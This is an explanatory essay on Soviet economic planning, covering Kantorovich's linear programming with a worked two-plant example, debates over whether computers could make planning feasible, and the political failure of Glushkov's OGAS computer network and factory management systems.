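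By the 1960s Lange thought his own procedure was out of date. In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), he argued that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a pre-electronic computing device, slow and prone to swings. He still kept a place for it, because some problems might be too big for any computer and people already bought their consumer goods in shops. For long-term investment, though, he thought computers could calculate the future prices that planners needed, which markets had never done. Current prices were not enough, because a large investment would change the conditions they reflected.

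This dealt with the number of equations. Don Lavoie, a later defender of Mises whom Cottrell and Cockshott criticise, held that the number was never the main problem, because planners could not write the equations down. If he was right, Lange's computer could not compute a plan until someone had supplied it with the foreman's knowledge.

### Kantorovich's method

In 1938 the laboratory of the Soviet plywood trust asked Kantorovich, then 26, how to divide several kinds of timber among machines that peeled them at different speeds. He saw that many industrial problems had the same form, and in 1939 he published a general method for them. Mathematicians now call it linear programming, which means finding the best value of a linear goal subject to linear limits on resources. George Dantzig and others reinvented it in the United States in the 1940s.

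Take an invented case with two plants, each of which can divide its day between two products in any proportion.

| | Steel, if it makes only steel | Cement, if it makes only cement |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 4 units a day | 8 units a day |
| Plant B | 3 units a day | 3 units a day |

Their ministry wants as many building sets as possible, and each set needs one unit of steel and one of cement. Suppose first that each plant makes equal amounts of steel and cement. Plant A spends two-thirds of its day on steel and makes about 2.67 units of each. Plant B splits its day in half and makes 1.5 of each. Together they make about 4.17 sets. A planner who drew up material balances for this plan would find nothing wrong, because no steel or cement is left over.

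The ministry can still do better. Each unit of steel that plant A makes costs two units of cement that it could have made instead, while at plant B the same steel costs only one. So plant B should concentrate on steel, even though plant A is faster at both products. Write *a* and *b* for the share of the day that each plant spends on steel, and *s* for the number of sets:

maximise *s*

subject to *s* ≤ 4*a* + 3*b* (steel)

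and *s* ≤ 8(1 − *a*) + 3(1 − *b*) (cement)

with *a* and *b* between 0 and 1

If plant B makes only steel, then *b* = 1, and the plants produce 3 + 4*a* of steel and 8(1 − *a*) of cement. These are equal when 12*a* = 5, so plant A should spend 5/12 of its day on steel. The same plants working the same hours then produce 14/3, or about 4.67, sets, which is 12 percent more than before.

Kantorovich's method also produces what economists call shadow prices. A shadow price is the gain in the plan's goal from one more unit of a scarce resource. Call the shadow price of steel *p* and that of cement *q*, both measured in sets. A set contains one unit of each, so *p* + *q* = 1. Plant A makes both products, so a day on steel must be worth as much as a day on cement. Otherwise, shifting time from one to the other would raise output. That gives 4*p* = 8*q*, so steel is worth 2/3 of a set and cement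 1/3. To check the steel price, suppose the plan receives one extra unit of steel from outside. Plant A can then move time to cement, and output rises from 4.67 sets to 5.33, a gain of 2/3 of a set.

The plants' time has a price too. A day at plant A is worth 4 × 2/3 = 8/3 sets. A day at plant B is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2 sets if the plant makes steel, but only 1 if it makes cement. Together the two days are worth 14/3 sets, which is the plan's whole output. No plan can do better, because at these prices plant A cannot make goods worth more than 8/3 sets in a day, and plant B cannot make goods worth more than 2, however they divide their time.

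For a whole economy the problem has the same form. The American statistician Cosma Shalizi writes it in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) as:

maximise *v·y* subject to *Cy* ≤ *x*

Here *y* lists the outputs, *v* the value of a unit of each, and *x* the resources available. The table *C* shows how much of each resource a unit of each output uses. The method gives every resource a shadow price λ and looks for the plan that maximises *v·y* − λ·(*Cy* − *x*), so overusing a resource lowers the total. At the optimum, the total value of the output equals the total value of the resources at these shadow prices.

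Reformers liked these prices because they seemed to make detailed orders unnecessary. If the ministry announced that steel was worth 2/3 and cement 1/3, a manager at plant B who wanted to maximise the value of his output would choose steel without being told to. But plant A's manager would earn 8/3 a day from either product, so any split would suit him. Only 5/12 gives the right proportions for the sets, so the ministry would still have to tell him how much to make.

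### The quarrel over value

Kantorovich had answered Mises on one point by deriving prices from physical data and a stated goal, without a market or private owners. Soviet ideologists still disliked these prices because they held to Marx's labour theory of value, which says that a good's value depends on the labour time society needs to make it. Under this theory, a machine passes on the labour that went into building it, and untouched land has no value.

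Suppose plants A and B each employ a hundred workers and their machines took equal labour to build. A day's work at either plant then contains the same amount of labour, but a day at plant A has a shadow price 2/3 of a set higher because A is the better plant. A fertile field would earn a similar premium over a stony one. To an orthodox Marxist, these premiums looked like profit and rent, the incomes of capitalists and landlords. Soviet practice followed the doctrine fairly closely. Factories paid nothing for their land, and until the economic reform of 1965 most paid no charge for the capital the state gave them, so managers had little reason to use either sparingly.

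During the war Kantorovich wrote a book applying his method to the whole economy, and Gosplan turned it down. At one discussion a statistician reportedly pointed out that Pareto, whom Mussolini admired, had also talked about an optimum. The book did not appear until 1959. Kantorovich called his prices "objectively determined valuations" and argued in an appendix that they were proportional to the labour each good required in the optimal plan.

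Shalizi examines that appendix in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). The proof shows only that the valuations are proportional to the required amount of whichever input comes first in the list. Kantorovich put labour first. If he had put water or electricity first, he would have proved a water or electricity theory of value. Shalizi doubts that such a good mathematician missed this and suspects the argument was ideological cover, though he admits he has no positive evidence that Kantorovich was insincere.

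The Leningrad economist Viktor Novozhilov had a more substantial way of reconciling the two. If one project takes a scarce machine, other projects must manage without it and use more labour. Novozhilov counted that extra labour as part of the first project's cost. Scarcity then appeared in the accounts as hours of work, which a Marxist could accept more easily. Marx himself, however, had not included the extra labour of other producers in a good's value.

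Kantorovich and Novozhilov had little political protection until Vasily Nemchinov, a statistician and full member of the Academy of Sciences, supplied it. Nemchinov had lost his post as head of an agricultural academy for defending genetics at the 1948 meeting where Lysenko triumphed. In 1958 he founded a laboratory for mathematical methods in economics, and the following year he edited a volume that reprinted Kantorovich's 1939 work alongside an essay by Novozhilov. In 1965 the three men received the Lenin Prize, Nemchinov posthumously. The labour theory of value remained official doctrine, but economists could now calculate prices for scarce capacity as long as they did not present these prices as a theory of value.

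### TsEMI and Gosplan

In 1963 the Academy turned Nemchinov's laboratory into the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, known by its Russian initials, TsEMI. Its director, Nikolai Fedorenko, was an economist who specialized in the chemical industry. By the end of the decade its staff had worked out a scheme for the whole country, the System of Optimal Functioning of the Economy, or SOFE.

SOFE began with a stated goal for the economy. A central model would calculate a broad plan and shadow prices for the main resources. Ministries and enterprises would solve their own smaller problems at those prices and report back, and the centre would revise its figures until the plans agreed. Enterprises would pay for capital, land and minerals according to their scarcity, and the state would judge them by their profits. In outline this was Lange's procedure of 1936, except that computers would correct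 the prices before anyone traded at them.

Gosplan took up parts of the mathematics but kept its balances. One reason was that the models lacked detail. In 1960 Soviet planners built their first input-output model, a table showing how much of each product goes into making every other. It distinguished only 157 products, and Cottrell and Cockshott judge that this left it with little practical use. A factory cannot work out what to build from a total for "machinery". Kantorovich made the same complaint about input-output tables in general, and he wanted much finer data than Gosplan had. Preparing even the available data took most of the effort. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, an essay on two books about Soviet planning, mentions a researcher who spent 90 percent of his time cleaning data and the rest modelling.

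SOFE would also have required officials to give up practices they relied on. Someone would have had to specify how much housing a tank was worth, and the Politburo, which shifted priorities during the year, had good reasons not to. Ministries that depended on bargaining would have faced prices they could not negotiate. The calculation also would not have helped a Gosplan official much when a steelworks failed to deliver. He needed to know which other mill could send the steel, and a balance sheet linked to named suppliers was more useful for that than a shadow price.

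Planners adopted linear programming for smaller jobs, such as routing freight and cutting sheet metal with less waste, where the goal was obvious and one office held the data. They never came close to testing it on the national plan, so their failure to adopt it there is better evidence about Soviet institutions than about the mathematics.

### Whether faster computers solve the problem

Cottrell and Cockshott, an economist and a computer scientist, argued in 1993 that the critics of planning relied on outdated ideas about computing. They took an estimate that the Soviet economy had 10 million products and asked how long a mid-1980s supercomputer would need to trace every product's requirements back through the whole economy.

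| Method, for *n* = 10 million products | Number of steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the equations exactly | *n*³ | 1.5 million years |
| Improve a guess over 20 rounds | 20*n*² | 3 years |
| The same, skipping inputs a product does not use | 20 × 100 × *n* | 17 minutes |

The last row depends on most products directly using only a small fraction of the others as inputs. Cottrell and Cockshott assume about a hundred inputs per product. They proposed collecting the data through cheap personal computers in every enterprise and letting consumers' purchases guide the production of consumer goods. Some Chinese advocates of big data have since made similar claims.

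The arithmetic is sound, but it solves an easier problem than Kantorovich's. Shalizi made this objection to Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, a 1990 paper that uses the same kind of calculation. The calculation starts from a list of desired outputs and one fixed way of making each good, then adds up what they require. For the two plants, it could show that the first plan uses two-thirds of plant A's day and half of plant B's for steel, but not that plant B should stop making cement. Shalizi calls the belief that adding up was the hard part "preposterously optimistic", though he notes that Cockshott later stated the full problem properly.

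His own estimate for the full problem is much more pessimistic. The best bound he cites on the time needed to solve a linear program with *n* variables grows roughly as *n*^3.5, so a problem with a thousand times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long. In 2012 good commercial software could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes, which he generously rounds down to one second. The economist Alec Nove had put the number of distinct Soviet products at 12 million. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to count goods separately by place. With a thousand places, the plan has 12 billion variables and takes about a thousand years to compute.

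As far as Shalizi knows, calculating only the prices, as reformers had hoped to do, is no easier than calculating the whole plan. He also considers splitting the economy into pieces that separate computers solve independently. That would be much faster, but each solution would leave out that piece's effects on the others, and the pieces would start to look like firms that need a market.

The thousand-year figure extrapolates from a worst-case guarantee, so it may overstate how long real economic problems would take. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved a better guarantee, which grows at roughly *n*^2.4. Under it, the same thousandfold increase in *n* multiplies the computing time by about 16 million instead of 30 billion. Scale is the weakest of Shalizi's objections, and he concedes that the range of what planners can compute will keep growing.

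His objection about non-convexity is harder to overcome. Linear programming assumes that a planner can always mix two workable plans. Suppose that plant A can make 4 steel or 8 cement in a day, but loses a quarter of the day whenever it switches products. Splitting the day evenly then gives 1.5 steel and 3 cement instead of 2 and 4. Any fixed cost has this effect, such as starting a furnace or flying a half-empty plane to Novosibirsk. The planner has to decide whether to incur each one, and fifty such decisions allow more than a thousand trillion combinations. Software can often rule out most of them, but no general method guarantees a quick answer. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Science Official reported in *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption*. The hypothesis sets a minimum on the time needed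 to solve some of the hardest problems of this kind. Disproving it would not by itself make them easy. Fixed costs are a problem for markets too, because they encourage monopoly and undermine the proofs that competition gives the best result.

Faster computation does not settle the choice of goal. The two plants had a simple goal because somebody had decided that a set contains one unit of each product. If a set needs two units of cement instead of one, plant A should spend only an eighth of its day on steel, and the shadow price of steel falls from 2/3 of a set to 1/2. Kantorovich's valuations were objective once the goal was fixed, but they changed when it did. He usually assumed that planners had already chosen the proportions of goods they wanted. Shalizi points out that choosing these proportions for a whole economy means ranking millions of goods against one another. Voters could not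 do this in detail, and neither could a dictator, who would have to leave most of the choices to his officials. The officials would make them through the bargaining and favouritism that the optimal plan was supposed to replace. Shalizi thinks markets count the whims of the rich above the needs of the poor, but he grants that producers learn from them what people will buy.

AI has made the mathematical part of planning easier. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave language models a single prompt describing a type of problem in managing inventories, queues or product ranges. The strongest model wrote algorithms that matched or beat the best existing methods on almost all the test cases. The goal and rules of each problem were written out in advance.

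On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by its AI, that settles a famous question about linear programming. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, counts it among the big advances in the field. Leonid Khachiyan, a Soviet mathematician, had proved in 1979 that a computer can solve any linear programme in weakly polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations may then grow with the number of digits in the data as well as with the size of the problem. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so the number of operations depends only on the problem's size and cannot rise because plant A's output is written as 4.0000001 instead of 4.

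This saves an economic planner little computation. In the guarantee Shalizi used, going from six accurate digits to twelve only doubles the work, and the thousand years comes from the number of products and places. A strongly polynomial algorithm can still take far too long on 12 billion variables, and it applies only to linear problems, so fixed costs are as hard to handle as before. It also needs the same inputs as Kantorovich's method did in 1939, so someone has to choose what goes into a set, and plant A's manager has to admit that he can make eight units of cement a day.

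## Why the Soviet Union never built its national planning network

Computing a plan required accurate figures from tens of thousands of factories. Between 1959 and 1970 two Soviet computer specialists, first Anatoly Kitov and then Viktor Glushkov, proposed collecting them through a nationwide computer network. Party leaders endorsed the idea more than once, but nobody built the network. Much of the resistance came from the agencies it was supposed to serve.

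### Kitov's two letters

Kitov, the officer who had found Wiener's book in a secret library, held a senior post at the Ministry of Defence's Computing Centre No. 1. In January 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev that computers could make economic planning more efficient. Santos Junior (2024) recounts in *A Internyet comunista* that Khrushchev apparently never read the letter. Leonid Brezhnev, who later replaced him, approved of the letter and convened a commission, and the government resolved to make more computers and use them in the economy.

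In October Kitov sent a second letter, known as the "Red Book", which asked for much more. It proposed a single network of computer centres for both the armed forces and the economy, on sites protected from attack. The armed forces would need all its capacity in a war. Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that in peacetime they would have too little data to keep the machines busy, so the centres could work on economic problems. Kitov also criticised the armed forces for keeping computers so much to themselves.

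Kitov's proposal would have given civilian planners computer time they could not otherwise get, but the Ministry of Defence would have lost exclusive use of its machines and received nothing in exchange. Accounts differ on how his letter reached the ministry. Santos Junior writes that ministry officials intercepted it, while TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* says the Kremlin sent it to them for evaluation. Either way, the people Kitov had criticised judged his proposal. They rejected it, and by 1961 he had lost his party membership, his army career and his post at the computing centre.

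Kitov may have been the first person to propose a national computer network for civilian use, according to a draft paper by Peters summarised in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*. He kept arguing for one in print, then moved into medical computing. In the 1970s he proposed a network for the health service, and Santos Junior notes that officials were friendlier this time. A health network probably threatened fewer people because it could stay inside one ministry.

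### Glushkov's design

Glushkov, a mathematician, directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv. He was also enthusiastic about Marx, which was less common among Soviet computer scientists than one might expect. In 1961 and 1962 he proposed an automated system to run the economy. Officials praised parts of the proposal but thought it would cost too much, so he revised it. The later versions became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System.

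The plan for OGAS had three levels. Computers in factories and offices would record local data, regional centres would check and combine them, and a centre in Moscow would oversee the whole network. The machines would exchange data over telephone lines, and people could also send one another messages by something like electronic mail. Under the existing system, when a furnace failed at a steelworks, the works reported the loss on paper, and its customers might learn of it weeks later. With OGAS, the local computer would report it at once, and a planner could look for another mill with steel to spare.

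The number of centres changed from one version to the next:

| Version | Local centres | Middle level | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glushkov's proposal, 1962–64 | About 20,000 | About 100 regional centres | One centre in Moscow |
| Glushkov and Fedorenko's plan, 1964–66 | Thousands | 30 to 50 centres in major cities | One centre in Moscow |
| Later official estimate | 22,000 | 200 territorial and 2,500 industry centres | Not stated |

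The first two rows follow Santos Junior, though P2P Foundation's *OGAS* gives several hundred regional centres for the 1962 design. The last row comes from *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), a study by an outside contractor for the CIA. Glushkov expected the full network to take about thirty years to build.

Glushkov also wanted to change how the economy used money. Santos Junior describes a plan to end the existing system of monetary exchange and carry out transactions by computer. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* makes the weaker claim that Glushkov wanted faster decisions and "maybe even electronic currency". In either version, the network's operators could have seen payments as they happened. Glushkov called the result "electronic socialism", and he intended to keep state plans rather than replace them with market prices.

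### Seven years of review

In 1963 the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers passed a joint resolution on computers in management. They approved the first experiments in factories and planned a state network of computer centres. Nikolai Fedorenko, who ran the optimal-planning institute TsEMI, joined Glushkov in designing the network.

The officials who had to carry out the resolution then began to argue about who would own the network. The Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic figures, had a strong claim because it had been setting up calculating stations in the main regions and cities since 1960. Clerks at these stations used punched-card machines to do the bookkeeping for local organisations. If the Administration ran the network, it would control the data that everyone else needed, and Gosplan would depend on a rival for the figures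 it used in planning. Gosplan had its own computing centre and wanted the leading role. But if Gosplan won, it could directly inspect the accounts of ministries that had spent decades hiding their factories' true capacity from it.

According to the CIA study, others thought the statistical agency and Gosplan were both too narrow to serve all the users, who included factories, ministries and the state committee for supplies. A neutral operator would have answered that complaint, but both agencies would have lost control. While they argued, specialists analysed the proposed network from 1964 to 1966 and found that the necessary hardware did not exist.

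TsEMI lacked the space and computing power to lead the project. Gerovitch writes in Baltic Worlds that its staff worked in a few crowded rooms with no computer until 1967, when they received a slow and unreliable Ural-14B. They had no building of their own, so they installed it in a local high school. Its capacity was so limited that they had to link it to a better machine in Leningrad to run a few experiments, creating the institute's first network.

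In the mid-1960s TsEMI's economists revived Kitov's idea and asked the Ministry of Defence to let civilians use the network it was building. This time the ministry objected over money. Its officials replied that they got as much money for technology as they asked for, while the economists got nothing, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." They presumably expected a shared project to attract questions about cost that a secret one did not. TsEMI soon dropped the network and concentrated on mathematical models.

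The government did not formally give up on the network. Using declassified archives, Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026) found in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* that a December 1967 Council of Ministers decree on computer production again recognised the need for a network of computer centres. e-flux's *The Great Accelerator* credits ARPANET, the American network from which the internet grew, with reviving the Politburo's interest in Glushkov's plan. It dates the news of ARPANET to 1968, which seems a little early, since the network's first computers were connected in 1969.

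### The Politburo meeting of 1 October 1970

When Glushkov went to the Kremlin on the morning of 1 October 1970, the Politburo seemed likely to approve the scheme and move on to the stages of construction. Brezhnev, by then the party's general secretary, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, had promised their support, according to the New East Digital Archive, but neither was there.

Vasily Garbuzov, the minister of finance, led the opposition. His ministry drew up the state budget and supervised how enterprises used their money. If payments ran through Glushkov's network, another organisation would see that money move sooner and in more detail than the ministry did. Garbuzov instead proposed unconnected local computer centres that would do only technical work, so each ministry could have computers without sharing its accounts.

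The Politburo turned down the national network but allowed the local centres. Nobody has fully explained why its two most powerful members stayed away from the meeting. Santos Junior reports a suspicion that Garbuzov, the finance minister, had pressed them beforehand and threatened reprisals if they accepted OGAS. That is possible, but the outcome can be explained without it. Garbuzov's objections would begin at once, while the complete network would not arrive until about 1990 on Glushkov's timetable.

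### What the party congress approved in 1971

The Twenty-Fourth Party Congress met six months later, and accounts of its effect on OGAS seem to conflict. The CIA study says that the congress absorbed the earlier network of computer centres into "an even grander plan to create OGAS", and treats the idea as approved. Santos Junior says that OGAS had already failed and that the party supported only local systems.

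There is good evidence that OGAS became official policy. *Technology and Decision Making* (Conyngham, 1980) describes it as the most important large-scale Soviet effort of the 1970s to improve economic control. Its full official title covered data collection, reporting, planning and management.

The work that followed looks much more like Garbuzov's proposal. The government paid for individual automated management systems, known as ASUs, in ministries, regions and factories. In Glushkov's scheme these were a first stage, in which officials would choose equipment, train staff and decide what data to collect, but they became nearly the whole project. Santos Junior counts 199 computer centres in 1971 and 1,095 in 1985, and says that they were not connected to one another. According to the CIA study, there were some connections, but relatively few factory computers had a direct link to ministry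 or regional networks.

The congress seems to have approved the national system as a goal, while the government funded its separate parts. Glushkov could keep promoting OGAS, and officials reconsidered it in 1976 and 1977, but no ministry had to connect its computers to a rival ministry's. He was still trying to connect the parts when he died in January 1982.

### Why the network failed

Lack of money alone does not explain the decision not to build the network. The Soviet government spent about a billion roubles on automated management systems (ASUs) between 1966 and 1970 and six billion between 1976 and 1980, and planned to spend eleven billion over the next five years. It was willing to pay for large numbers of management computers, as long as each organisation had its own.

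The hardware shortage was a more serious obstacle. Bodrova and colleagues report that American computer output in 1968 was 22 times Soviet output, and that total American computing power was 65 times the Soviet total. In 1971 Soviet factories made 450 Minsk-32 computers and 17 of the more powerful BESM-6. At that rate, it would have taken about 43 years to put one of these machines in each of 20,000 local centres, even if nobody else received any. Many Minsk-32s also came with the minimum of accessories, because industry did not make enough external devices.

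These figures suggest that Glushkov's full network would have been finished very late and probably worked poorly, but they do not explain why officials refused to connect the computers they already had. A small network would have needed only a few machines and telephone lines, and the armed forces were already building one. ARPANET started this way. Its modest aim was to let research groups share computers, and no American government department had to give up its accounts to make it work.

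Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, reverses the usual Cold War contrast. In his account, American researchers collaborated with the help of well-managed state subsidies, while Soviet agencies competed for resources without regulation. This fits the record well. Statisticians and planners fought over who should own the network, and the Ministry of Defence refused to share because sharing might cost it money. Several of these officials were willing to have a network if it belonged to them.

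Peters's explanation is incomplete, because a party-state should have been able to regulate that competition. The Politburo controlled appointments and could have removed Garbuzov or ordered the generals to cooperate. It had imposed its priorities on the same ministries to build missiles and nuclear weapons. Its members must not have wanted this network enough to overrule its opponents.

Gerovitch puts more weight on how the network would have affected officials' power. He argues in Baltic Worlds that computerised decisions threatened the existing hierarchy, and that officials at every level slowed the reform to a halt with endless reviews and reorganisations. Without a wider economic reform, the network had no clear purpose. His 2008 paper "InterNyet", as quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), describes reformers trying to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the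 government itself defined".

Glushkov met a small version of this problem in his own institute. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he dictated in hospital in his last days, he explains that he delegated decisions to his deputies and tried not to interfere. This worked with two levels of management but much less well with three or more, because the deputies would not delegate in turn. They were especially unwilling to give up the allocation of flats, which was a matter of "real power" in the institute. OGAS required officials at three levels across the whole country to give up control over far more than housing.

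Peters and Gerovitch agree on most of the events, and their explanations are easy to combine. Officials competed for control of information because it protected their budgets and their freedom to bargain. The two differ mainly on what might have saved the project. If Peters is right that the trouble was unregulated competition, a determined leader could perhaps have forced the agencies to cooperate. If Gerovitch is right, such a leader might have built the network and still received false figures, because the people who entered the data would have had the same reasons to protect themselves. The history of the factory data makes Gerovitch's view more persuasive, but the evidence is indirect because no Soviet leader ever tried to force such cooperation.

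Some reform economists instead objected that the network might work. In the early 1960s Evsei Liberman had proposed judging enterprises by their profits as well as their output, and Kosygin's 1965 economic reform took up part of this idea. Reformers who wanted factories to make more of their own decisions had reason to distrust a network that made it easier for Moscow to issue detailed orders. Gerovitch's "InterNyet" includes liberal economists among the groups in the dispute, according to the abstract in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*.

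The economists' worry was reasonable. Conyngham calls OGAS the "technological variant of reform" and an alternative to the failed changes of 1965. The CIA study likewise finds that the approval of OGAS gave factory computing a stronger top-down emphasis. Fedorenko hoped for a looser system, with more direct dealings between enterprises and a limited market, but from 1967 his critics were demanding his dismissal and the closure of TsEMI. The economists' objections probably did not decide the matter in 1970. Kosygin, who had sponsored the reform they wanted to protect, was one of the two leaders said to have promised Glushkov their support.

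## What happened when computers reached Soviet factories

By the early 1980s, planned spending on the separate management systems (ASUs) that the Politburo preferred to OGAS was eleven times what the government had spent in the late 1960s. According to the CIA study of factory computing, at the end of 1985 the country had 3,672 enterprise management systems for supplies, schedules, plans and accounts, and 4,651 process-control systems, which ran physical equipment.

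Only 8.4 percent of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises had one of the management systems, though about a third of those with more than 500 employees did. Most enterprises without one used adding machines, punched cards or abacuses, or sent their paperwork to the Central Statistical Administration. In 1982 that agency used computers for only 13 percent of the information it received from its 91,000 client organisations.

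Even managers who had a computer mostly ran their factories as before. The study attributes this partly to bad Soviet equipment, but more to managers having little reason to use it well.

### A factory with 20 units to hide

Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year and its plan target is 100. The director earns a bonus of 1,000 roubles for meeting the target, plus 10 roubles for each unit above it. The ministry sets each new target at the previous year's output. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) calls this ratchet "an almost universal feature of economic planning". In the third year a supplier fails, and the factory can make only 105 units.

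An open director makes as much as he can. A cautious one makes 102 units every year and keeps quiet about the rest.

| Year | Capacity | Open director: target | Output | Bonus | Cautious director: target | Output | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 120 | 1,200 | 100 | 102 | 1,020 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 1,000 | 102 | 102 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 105 | 120 | 105 | 0 | 102 | 102 | 1,000 |
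| Total | | | 345 | 2,200 | | 306 | 3,020 |

The cautious director makes 39 fewer units and earns 820 roubles more.

Suppose a computer program cuts waste and raises the factory's capacity by 5 percent, to 126 units in a normal year and about 110 in the bad one. The cautious director gains nothing from the extra capacity, because he was only making 102. But the program needs true figures for stocks and machine time. If the ministry sees those figures in the first year, it will raise the target to at least 120, and he will lose his 1,000 roubles in the third year.

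The result depends on the bad year. If the supplier had not failed, the open director would have earned 3,200 roubles and the cautious one 3,020. A director who expected to change jobs after the first year would also do better to make all 120 units. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987) likewise shows that managers hide capacity only under certain conditions, and that planners can use the ratchet to learn how fast average capacity is growing. Keren, Miller and Thornton, in *The Ratchet*, find that the ratchet typically, but not always, keeps output below capacity. Soviet factories worked amid chronic shortages, so most directors could probably expect a bad year before long.

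Soviet leaders knew about part of this problem. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Weitzman 1976) analyses a reform that tied the bonus to how ambitious the target was, as well as to whether the factory met it. That gave a director some reason to accept 120, but he still had a reason to refuse as long as planners based future targets on present results.

### What managers did with the machines

Soviet enterprises had to guess their production plans when they requested metals, because requests were due 125 days before the start of the year and most enterprises received their orders only about a month before it. Calculating how much steel a factory needed seems like an ideal job for a computer, since the program only multiplies the number of products in the plan by the steel in each one, but the result depended on that guess.

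Directors also wanted to keep padding their requests for supplies. This was easy when the paperwork was done by hand, and a director who was caught could sometimes blame a "calculating error". With a computer, he had to either falsify the figures for how much steel each product used, which upset every other calculation that relied on them, or alter the printout, which an inspector might notice. Reporting honestly was not much safer. The ministry kept cutting the Barnaul Radio Factory's requests, even though the factory had one of the most celebrated computer systems in the country and sent accurate reports.

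Other problems came from outside the factory. The television plant in Lviv installed a production-monitoring system designed for deliveries timed to the minute, but planners scheduled them only to within three or four months, so the plant lost almost as much working time as before. In 1983 S. Golobokov, who had once hoped computers would discipline suppliers, wrote of the metals industry that computers "will not help at all" under such conditions. Suppliers and railways could meet their own plans whether or not the goods arrived when the customer needed them.

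Factory managers had practices they did not want recorded. They had to pay workers left idle by late supplies, and an integrated system could show that those wages were unearned. When a month's output fell short, they sometimes counted some of the next month's output so they could report that they had met the plan. Sensors on the machines would have exposed this too. The study suggests that factories had few such sensors partly because neither the directors nor their superiors wanted them.

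Planning offered larger savings. At one Moscow electrical factory, the annual plan contained more than 8,000 documents and 4 million items of data. Preparing a plan could take a large enterprise six months, and recalculating it after the ministry changed something took another three or four. Computers could help with that work, but they were less useful for finding the best plan, which might need supplies that nobody had allocated. In the oil industry, the ministry had to divide up targets that none of its enterprises could meet. Programmers calculated optimal plans for the oil workers, but the workers followed the official plans, which determined their bonuses. Only two of 22 models for the construction industry had been put to practical use ten years later.

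One contributor to a Soviet discussion, quoted in the study, said there were two planning mechanisms, "the real and the normative", and that designers had built everything for the normative one. The fishing ministry did better by letting trawler captains choose compromise plans, which were 3 to 4 percent better than the traditional ones but 7 to 8 percent worse than the optimum.

That left accounting, which took up 40 to 50 percent of the systems' calculations in the 1970s. A director could use computers to replace accounting clerks without revealing much. According to the study, a system that measured everything directly and analysed the results would have left him "naked before his critics". Each department kept its own computer files, so discrepancies between them could remain, and superiors still wanted the same reports as before. Most of the output therefore reproduced the old paper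 listings.

Some factories saved labour this way, but in others half-automated procedures took more work than manual ones. The country's paperwork did not shrink. The Wilson Quarterly, summarising Gerovitch, reports that by 1985 economic agencies were producing 800 billion documents a year, about 3,000 for each Soviet citizen. A factory manager needed signatures from 60 officials to produce a flat iron.

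### Why process control spread faster

In 1981–85 Soviet industry added about 520 process-control systems a year and only 180 management systems. Counting systems rather than factories may exaggerate the difference, because one large plant could have several process controllers. The trend toward process control is still clear, and planners intended to install over 5,000 more of these systems by 1990.

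A process controller, like a thermostat, takes its readings from an instrument, and the engineer who installed the instrument usually wants it to be accurate. But a management system gets much of its data from people whose pay depends on what they report.

Viktor Danilov-Danilyan, who headed a laboratory at the Academy of the National Economy, drew a similar distinction in a 1986 article translated in the American government series *USSR Report* (JPRS, 1987). He thought engineers could fully automate a technical process but not an organisation, because in an organisation people are both the controllers and the controlled. In the early 1970s most specialists had expected an ASU to grow into a new system of economic management. By 1986, he wrote, most people used "ASU" to mean a computer centre and its staff.

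He also blamed the way designers introduced the systems, often presenting them as "something of a gift of science" to factories that had not asked for them and did not use them. He concluded that automation was not the main way to improve management.

Another, more mundane explanation for the gap is that process controllers did not need a telephone line to Moscow, and that until the early 1980s industry sent most of its cheaper minicomputers to engineers rather than managers. Both explanations are probably right, but the installation figures cannot show how much each contributed.

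### The case against the machines

Soviet computers were bad enough to discourage even honest managers from using them. CNN Money (1985) reported that the leading models were copies of mainframes that IBM had stopped making six to ten years earlier, and that East Germany made better copies. The most widely used mainframes broke down about once a week. The Ministry of the Radio Industry serviced fewer than 40 percent of the computers it made, and the electronics ministry serviced none of its computers. Organisations without a service contract typically waited two months for a repair.

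Trained staff were also scarce, at least at first. Holland's *Soviet Cybernetics Review* (1971) noted that the ministry for electrical engineering had found only 27 percent of the engineers it was looking for.

Telephone lines were worse. Users could send data over the public network for only nine minutes in every hour, at a practical limit of about 300 bits per second and with as many as one error per thousand characters. At five characters per item, the Moscow factory's plan of 4 million items would have taken about 41 days to send, working day and night, and could have picked up to 20,000 errors along the way. The study attributes the scarcity of direct links between factories and ministries more to equipment than to resistance.

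Inside the factory, the evidence points more towards incentives. The same computer, with the same breakdowns, did plenty of accounting and very little optimisation, although the comparison is imperfect because optimisation needs more memory and better data. The history of complaints is also suggestive. As machines improved, users stopped naming hardware as their main problem, yet many managers were less willing to adopt a management system than they had been twenty years earlier. However, the study bases this partly on a discussion among specialists, and a survey of directors would be stronger evidence.

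Mainframes also stood idle while other organisations went without. In 1986 the most common type ran for 11 hours each working day but did useful calculations for only three or four of them. Faults and missing equipment explain some of the gap. But officials judged computer centres by the hours their machines ran, so the centres had little reason to care what the machines were calculating.

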